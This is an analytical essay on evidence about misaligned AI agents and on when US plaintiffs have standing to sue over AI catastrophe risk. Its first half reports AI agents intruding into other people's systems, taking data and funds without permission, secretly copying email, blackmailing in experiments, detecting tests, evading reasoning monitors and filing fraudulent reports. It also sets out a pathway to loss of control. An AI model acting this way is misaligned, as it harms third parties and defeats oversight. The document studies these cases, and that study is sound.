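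The last two cases are mixed evidence, because the models showed some tendency to stop. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked back this claim, according to a list of criticisms discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The claim is somewhat plausible for Opus 4.7, whose behaviour looks more like a malfunction because it thought it was attacking the fictional company it had been told to attack. It is less plausible for a model that realised it had reached strangers' accounts and continued for a time.

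Government websites have been a frequent target. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no sign of patient records among them. In another case, which OpenAI marked "critical", a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website without permission. According to Forlini, questions about whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning before it went ahead. A third agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

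Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes further cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or reached restricted data. Some involved U.S. federal, state or local government sites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the cases significantly less severe than its four earlier incidents.

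On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that a safety measure, training models to resist malicious instructions, contributed to the misbehaviour. The problem extends beyond American companies. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

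No one knows how many such incidents there have been. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. California's attorney general counts 80 at the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By the start of October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect many organisations and a prosecutor has reason to count incidents broadly.

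Outside trackers' counts differ even more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases across the major developers when it called for independent investigations after the breach. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted about 340 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, compared with its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The rise could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that more people are using them, or that more people are reporting incidents.

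The published cases are also a poor sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which removes one source of exaggeration, but METR relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold examined 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. A plaintiff can use this record to show that intrusions recur, but an insurer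 would want a rate of intrusions per thousand hours of use, which is not available.

### Controlled experiments

Researchers can test how often a model misbehaves when they give it a reason to. In the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment*, published with Anthropic in 2025, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, Anthropic now lists behaviour resembling blackmail among the risks it describes to investors.

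In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticised this kind of research, comparing it with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They argued that studies of AI "scheming" are too quick to attribute human motives to models, and often lack proper control conditions or a clear theory of what scheming is. A 96% blackmail rate shows that a model can produce the behaviour under pressure, but it does not measure how often a model would do so in an office.

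Part of this criticism does not apply to the July breach, since nobody at OpenAI designed the test to make agents attack Hugging Face. The part about motives still applies, because METR's account of what the agents wanted relies on their written reasoning, much of it sorted by other AI models. The agents also used words such as "swarm" and "collective" for themselves, which can suggest more unity than there was, since they often got in each other's way.

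In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had used social engineering (manipulating people) to achieve their goals. Of 19 recorded actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Hindustan Times. Comparing how manipulative the two models are would also require knowing how many runs each had and how many chances it got in each run.

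Tests are harder to interpret when models can tell that they are being tested. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was a test. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better in some tests at evading the monitors that read a model's reasoning, according to the extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model may therefore behave well in a test only because it knows it is being watched, and a bad result can also mislead if the model treats the scenario as a game.

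OpenAI's analysis of its own training data partly avoids this problem because it compares the same model at different stages. It found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run. This is good evidence that training can strengthen the behaviour, but it comes from one run at one company, and OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight to look for exactly what had gone wrong.

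### What developers say about their own models

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, raised the rating to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, as thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes.

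Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on there being no such misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that these abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each of these would weaken the evidence that there is no hidden misalignment.

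METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. thezvi sums up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so it carries less weight than a full audit. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

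OpenAI's published categories measure what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, given their capabilities, their tendencies and the company's safeguards. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra places the model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released to reach "High" for self-improvement. A model can have critical hacking ability and still pose a low risk of catastrophe, provided the safeguards work and the model does what people want. A lawyer who quotes "Critical" as a probability of disaster would therefore be misreading it.

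A company's sacrifices can be better evidence of how seriously it takes a risk than its written statements. After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its most advanced training. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment first. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the decision was precautionary and that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Both companies gave up time in a race with competitors, so they probably take the risk seriously, but neither decision shows how large they think the risk is. A six-week delay is a small loss compared with a catastrophe and would be sensible even if the probability were small.

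In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that agents might alter code, hack other systems or complete financial transactions before anyone can intervene, and that the company might lose the ability to monitor what its models do, according to TRT Haber. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and the warning includes no estimate of probability. It does show that Anthropic recognises the possibility, which may matter in a case that depends on foreseeability.

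Better evidence may come from inside OpenAI. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there assessing, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert human oversight and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The evaluators still have much more access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

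### Expert probabilities

Amodei has put the chance that AI development goes very badly at 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hindustan Times reports that he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

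These two numbers measure different events. Hubinger's is for extinction by a specific date, while Amodei's covers a vaguer range of bad outcomes, some of which might involve misuse instead of misalignment. Neither corresponds to the statutory question of whether a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. An estimate of things going "badly" does not give a minimum for the probability of such an incident, but an estimate of extinction gives a rough one, because any event that killed everyone would also kill more than 50 people.

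It is hard to know how much to discount statements by AI company employees, since an executive may gain from making a product sound powerful or from encouraging rules that burden smaller competitors. But Hubinger was agreeing with a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and admitting that his employer had no adequate plan. Plaintiffs may find such a statement useful as an admission. The circumstances also suggest that he was sincere, though his 10% estimate could still be inaccurate.

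Surveys depend less on any one person's motives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this outcome would result from a human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which explains how the inconsistency could arise, but a twofold difference from wording alone suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. The survey also predates every incident described here.

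Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such numbers in policy at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Without past cases, a well-tested theory can sometimes serve instead, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Human extinction through AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a number makes such judgement look more precise than it is. A forecaster with a good record on elections has not shown skill at predicting a unique event decades away.

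Defenders of the estimates reply that governments cannot avoid judging the probability. A legislature that does nothing because the numbers are unreliable has in effect treated the risk as small, without better evidence for doing so. Numbers also reveal disagreements that a word like "serious" can hide. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% can look for the assumption they disagree on.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a cost-benefit analysis should not depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is put at 10% or 25%. But their argument does not show that the risk is small, and it applies equally to anyone who puts the chance at one in a million. The estimates are still good evidence that many informed people do not regard catastrophe as fanciful. That could help to justify a disclosure law, but an advocate of a halt needs more, and has to argue from the steps by which a catastrophe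 would happen.

### From an unauthorised intrusion to a catastrophe

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes a lack of concrete accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to a catastrophic threat. Chin divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In July, the hazard was a set of models that could hack and would exceed their instructions, and the event was the intrusion. The consequence was some lost data and two weeks of repair work, but a catastrophe would need several further steps.

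| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents exceed their instructions and enter other people's systems | Observed | Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2. Many agents cooperate for days before their developer notices | Observed, in one case | The Hugging Face breach |
| 3. More capable models keep the same tendencies | Inferred | Similar alignment results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
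| 4. Agents keep operating after people try to stop them | Disputed | Amodei's prediction of a persistent botnet; no real case |
| 5. Their actions kill many people or cause enormous damage | Disputed | Expert predictions; known incidents caused limited harm |
| 6. People never regain control | Disputed | Theory and expert judgement |

The third step is a reasonable inference, but it could be wrong. According to Forlini, OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. If bad grading caused the July behaviour, these changes should reduce it. Early signs are not very encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and on October 6 one of the models OpenAI uses as graders tried to submit fraudulent reports. Developers may also have less time to fix such problems.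 thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At the central estimate, a year of progress would take a little over six months.

The fourth step separates a security breach from a lasting loss of control. To pass it, an agent would have to keep running on computers that its developer does not control. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on July 13, and OpenAI's staff could still end the test runs. There was one hint of persistence in early July, when OpenAI cleared the agents' message board and agents in the next round of tests soon built another. They did so because they were stuck on their tasks, and there is no evidence that they were resisting a shutdown.

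In a September essay, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports the prediction. Part of his argument is sound, because models are getting better at hacking and the July agents already showed that they could cooperate. But those agents reached only parts of Hugging Face's systems, parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some other outside environments, such as a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. The internet consists of millions of networks with different owners and defences, and their defenders will also have better AI. Amodei's claim is also about what a swarm could do, not how likely it is to do it.

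Damage on the scale he describes would easily meet the statutory threshold if it counted as property loss. It is less clear how a cyberattack would kill many people, though an attack on hospitals or a power grid could. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks loss-of-control events could easily spread to financial markets. The incidents so far are little help in judging how likely such outcomes are, since none involved agents trying to cause physical harm.

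People can also easily blame AI for disasters it did not cause. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said that one of his technology contacts believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations have instead pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

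There is no direct evidence for the sixth step, and there may be none until it is too late to act. Those who take it seriously argue that an AI system much more capable than people could anticipate their attempts to stop it. Sceptics reply that no system has shown the capability or unity of purpose this would require. The July agents, which quarrelled over shared equipment and misunderstood their own exam, fit the sceptics' view better. But they made little effort to hide from people, and a later group might be more competent and more careful. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the breach a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get.

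The steps also depend on one another. Agents that could survive a determined attempt to shut them down would probably also be capable of serious damage, so evidence for the fourth step would make the fifth more likely. This is a reason to track whether Amodei's prediction comes true. He made it in September 2026, so the period he gave runs from March to September 2027.

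## Who can sue over harm that has not yet happened

A person who sues in a US federal court to prevent the rogue botnet that Amodei predicts must first show standing, meaning a sufficient personal or legally recognised stake in the case. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has read this to impose three requirements. The plaintiff must have a concrete and personal injury that has already happened or is imminent, the injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to remedy or prevent it.

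A judge decides whether a plaintiff has standing before considering the merits, so a judge can agree that AI is dangerous and still have no power to hear the case. Catastrophic risk makes all three requirements for standing hard to meet, because the harm has not happened yet, it threatens everyone alike, and several companies could cause it.

### How likely the harm must be

The U.S. Supreme Court set the strictest rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations challenged a new surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It considered the feared interception too speculative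 because it would happen only if the government targeted the foreign contacts, chose this law over its other surveillance powers, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting communications and captured the plaintiffs' own words in them.

Catastrophe from misalignment also depends on a chain of events. If five independent steps each had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 3%. The justices in *Clapper* were also reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers, such as intelligence officials and judges, would use their judgement. That reluctance is less of an obstacle for someone suing over AI, because an AI agent that attacks a hospital is the defendant's own product, and a court could treat its behaviour as a matter for technical evidence. But the plaintiff would still have to predict that the company's staff, and everyone else who might intervene,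 would fail to stop the agent.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had standing because they had paid for measures to keep their conversations confidential, such as travelling abroad to talk in person. The Court disagreed, saying people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a harm that isn't certainly impending. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a bunker for fear of AI cannot sue on the basis of that expense. The plaintiffs also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could, but the Court said this was no reason to find standing. This rule is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue afterward.

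In a footnote to *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes allowed suits over a "substantial risk" of harm, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) it treated this as an alternative to "certainly impending" harm. An anti-abortion group wanted to repeat campaign statements that might break an Ohio law against false political claims. The Court let it sue before any prosecution, partly because an Ohio panel had already found probable cause that an earlier statement broke the law. Someone suing over AI risk could try to use the intrusions of 2026 as similar evidence of future harm. The intrusions are good evidence that more will follow, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause mass deaths.

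The Court has not said how large a "substantial" risk must be. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that a federal judge in New York threw out a copyright suit by news outlets and refused an injunction because the outlets had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word. The training data was so large that the model was unlikely to repeat any particular article. An extinction case would not have this weakness, because an event that killed everyone would kill the plaintiff. The plaintiff would only have to show that the event was likely enough.

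Whether someone can sue over a risk also depends on the remedy they seek. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. During the period at issue, it sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332, who had only been at risk, could not sue for damages in federal court. JD Supra, a legal publisher, recounts Justice Kavanaugh's example of a person driving a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she has no injury to be compensated for. The Court accepted that a risk can support an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", so a federal plaintiff who has only been exposed to AI risk has to seek an injunction rather than damages.

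Plaintiffs need standing for each remedy they request, so a past injury is not enough to seek an order against future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a motorist whom police had choked could seek damages, but he could not get an injunction against chokeholds unless he showed that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face could therefore sue over the July breach, but to get an injunction it would need evidence that it was likely to be attacked again.

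In *TransUnion*, the Court took no position on whether the distress of knowing about a risk counts as an injury. A plaintiff who has lost sleep over AI could argue that it does, but a judge might worry that accepting this argument would let anyone with a serious enough fear sue over almost anything.

### Small probabilities and shared harms

Some courts have accepted very small risks as grounds for standing. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a federal rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of non-fatal skin cancer. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this risk was enough for standing, but expressed no opinion on whether standing should be judged by such numbers. It inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half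 a million members would get cancer because of the rule. The group lost on the merits.

The inference in *NRDC* doesn't carry over to extinction, even though many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above 1 in 200,000. If 500,000 people each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the expected number of cases is 2.5, and the chance of at least one case is about 92%. If the same people face a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among them is also 2.5, but there is a 99.9995% chance that the event never happens and none of them is harmed. A court that considers expected harm should treat the two risks alike, or take extinction more seriously because death is worse than a treatable cancer. If the court instead considers whether anyone is likely to be hurt, it would accept the ozone claim in *NRDC* and reject an extinction claim with the same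 individual risk.

A judge could also refuse to rely on estimates of AI catastrophe, even high ones, because they rest on personal judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain. Scientists, by contrast, can estimate cancer cases from measured relationships between ozone, ultraviolet light and disease. The D.C. Circuit became more cautious within a year. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure monitors, it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. A company that added slightly to a tiny risk would probably be safe from suit under that rule.

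A harm that everyone shares can still support standing to sue if it is concrete. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Rising seas were already taking some of the state's coastal land. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state could sue even though climate change affects the whole world. The Court also found it enough that regulation would slow the damage somewhat, even if other countries kept polluting.

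A plaintiff suing over AI risk would want to rely on both points. The second depends on how the risks from different companies combine. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping one developer would cut the combined chance from about 4.9% to about 3.9%, a meaningful reduction. But if that developer's customers and researchers move to the other four, the combined chance may hardly change.

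Massachusetts was also a state protecting its own territory, and Congress had given litigants a right to challenge this kind of government decision. A private person suing OpenAI has neither advantage. Even a government needs a real injury. In 2025 the federal government sued Hawaii to stop it from bringing climate change lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *News Release 2026-17* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed the case because the United States lacked standing to sue over hypothetical future effects on itself.

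### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii who represented himself, asked a federal court in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had "comprehensive safety measures". In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that he had spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to create an Office of AI Safety, but the bills had died early. He described the order he wanted as a pause rather than a permanent ban. OpenAI would have to recommit 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research, follow its own published framework for building very capable AI, reform its governance, and guard against manipulation of democratic processes. It would also need protocols to protect Hawaii's culture and natural resources.

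The ruling in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025) lists five claims, all under state law. Hunt alleged that OpenAI had created a public nuisance, violated Hawaii's public trust doctrine, sold a defectively designed product, failed to warn people of its dangers and designed it negligently. He cited warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders in support. He also alleged that OpenAI had reduced its safety measures as its models became more capable, and had dropped significant guardrails against misinformation that April.

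OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in June. It argued that Hunt lacked standing and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports. The company also relied on the political question doctrine, under which federal courts decline to decide matters that belong to Congress or the president. OpenAI said a judge could not rule for Hunt without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". Hunt wrote that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to this president or this Congress.

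Hunt's reply is understandable, but it does not answer the legal point, since politicians' inaction does not entitle a court to decide a political question. A better answer would be that judges routinely decide product liability and nuisance cases, including cases about dangerous technologies. OpenAI's argument is stronger against the remedy, because to lift the injunction a judge would eventually have to decide how much safety research is enough for a company building general-purpose AI, and tort law gives very little guidance on that.

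On September 17, 2025, Judge Jill Otake dismissed the case for lack of standing. She found the alleged injuries too speculative and pointed to the complaint's repeated use of words such as "could", "may" and "potential". The complaint alleged that AI could disrupt professional jobs and tourism, might misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language, and had the potential to worsen inequality. The judge also considered these economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

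Hunt also had not shown that AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. He argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake. Judge Otake cited *Johnson v. Weinberger*, a 1988 case in which a computer specialist challenged American plans to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The appeals court held that his expertise gave him no special right to sue. She also quoted a California judge who had reminded plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when dismissing an earlier complaint about AI's risks to humanity.

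The case also failed on redress. Other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii even if OpenAI left, and Hunt had not explained how removing one company would solve the problems he described. He relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but the judge distinguished that case because Congress had given Hunt no procedural right to enforce.

Judge Otake did not decide how probable human extinction would have to be before someone could sue over it. The injuries she listed as speculative were mostly economic, cultural and political. She also applied the "certainly impending" test without discussing "substantial risk" as an alternative. The alternative would probably have made no difference here, because alleging only that something "could" happen doesn't show a substantial risk either. A plaintiff with detailed evidence about a particular danger might have a better argument.

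Judge Otake did not decide the political question argument and allowed Hunt to amend four of his five claims by October 8. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI, and the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI again argued that possible future harms are not injuries and that an order against one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No ruling on the amended complaint appears to have been reported since.

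### The collider case

The same federal court had already dealt with *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), a suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued because they feared that it might create a black hole or a form of exotic matter that would destroy the Earth. Their main claim was that the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, should have completed an environmental review. The district court dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small to make the collider a "major federal action" under the environmental statute.

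The appeals court affirmed in 2010 for lack of standing. It regarded the feared destruction as speculative and added that the United States did not control CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, so an American environmental review would not have prevented the harm. This second reason would not help OpenAI or Anthropic, which decide for themselves whether to train their models. A plaintiff suing over AI who could show a sufficiently likely injury would have a much easier time proving who was responsible for it.

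In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson criticised the courts for avoiding the merits. A judge cannot easily check the physics, and nearly everyone qualified to explain it belongs to a profession that wants the experiment to go ahead. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also fails when one possible outcome is the destruction of the planet. Johnson proposed that judges examine how a safety assessment was made, by asking whether the theory behind it is stable, whether the work contains mistakes, and whether the people who did it had a reason to reach a reassuring conclusion.

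Johnson's method suits frontier AI quite well. A judge who could not tell whether a model was misaligned could still find out that its developer wrote the risk assessment, that outside reviewers had limited access, and that earlier assessments had changed after unexpected incidents. But these facts would mostly show that an assessment of low risk is unreliable, which is not evidence that the risk is high. The method also concerns the merits, so it would help only a plaintiff who had already established standing.

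The collider has run for years without destroying anything. Physicists had good reason to expect this, because cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. No comparable natural experiment exists for highly capable AI, so the risk is harder to rule out, but a plaintiff also has less evidence of how large it is.

### Why later plaintiffs chose state law

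Hunt could have filed his state-law claims in a Hawaii court. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he said allow suits by people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue. Judge Otake did not dispute his reading, but said that a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

Article III does not bind state courts, which apply their own rules about who may sue. A defendant can sometimes move a state case to federal court, for instance when the parties come from different states. But if the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge normally has to send the case back. OpenAI might therefore win the same standing argument it won against Hunt and still have to defend the case in state court.

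State attorneys general have an easier route. Statutes authorise them to enforce consumer-protection law for the public, so they do not have to show that a particular person faces imminent harm. Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI in a state circuit court on June 1. In October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana brought separate suits under their own consumer-protection laws, accusing OpenAI of deceiving parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Infobae's *Una madre demandó a OpenAI por usar datos de sus hijos* (2026). California's attorney general sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

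When a state attorney general sues a company, the company cannot move the case to federal court merely because its headquarters are in another state, since a state is not a citizen of any state for that purpose. The attorney general still has to prove that the company broke the statute and that the requested order is a proper response to the violation. For example, even if the attorney general can clearly sue a company for misleading parents, the court must still decide whether it may restrict the training of new models.

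Private plaintiffs face a stricter rule under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law once allowed almost anyone to sue on behalf of the public. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. Even a reasonable fear of extinction does not meet this test. A customer who paid for a subscription because of a false safety claim probably could, but that loss has little to do with whether a future model will escape control.

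Organisations can also show a loss through diverted staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent roughly 200 hours or more advising doctors and responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that such time can count as lost money or property if the organisation had a genuine mission before the dispute and the practice threatens that mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing it does not count.

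Federal standing law is much stricter than California's. *Clapper* had already held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant. The same staff hours could therefore support standing in a California state court but not in a federal court.

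Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has tried the *Aetna* approach in a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST claims standing under the UCL because it spent staff time and resources on the incident. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that LASST filed the suit in California state court on September 29. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

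LASST's claim will probably depend on what its staff were doing. If they helped other organisations respond to the breach, the group closely resembles the doctors' association. If they mainly investigated OpenAI to sue it, the hours should not count. The two may be hard to separate for a group that practises public interest law, since much of its ordinary work could also be preparation for a case. An AI safety charity's general research budget should not qualify either, because the charity would have spent the money regardless of what OpenAI did.

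The nonprofits that asked in November for a halt to frontier development must satisfy the same rule. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and others filed their UCL suit against the five companies in San Francisco. Hunt was defeated by the objection that competitors would carry on. Naming five defendants partly answers that objection, although developers outside the suit could still continue. It does not show that the nonprofits themselves have lost money.

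### Suing a government instead

Climate campaigners have had some success suing governments for failing to protect people, rather than suing the companies that create the danger. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, which the court read to include protection from the serious effects of climate change on health and well-being.

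The Court turned away four women who had also applied as individuals, because it required exposure of high intensity and a pressing need for individual protection. The association could bring the case on behalf of people threatened by climate change without showing that any particular member met the individual test. Under American federal law, by contrast, an organisation suing for its members normally has to identify at least one who could have sued alone.

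Nobody seems to have brought a case like this over AI. Hunt came closest with his public trust claim, which relied on a doctrine that climate campaigners use in Hawaii. In opposing OpenAI's motion to dismiss, he cited the 2024 settlement of young people's climate suit against the state's transport department (MLex, *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied*, 2025). Judge Otake dismissed the claim without leave to amend because the doctrine imposes duties on the state and Hunt had sued only a private company. Suing Hawaii for failing to regulate AI would have avoided that mistake, but Hunt would still have had to persuade a court that a doctrine about land, water and other natural resources covers chatbots.

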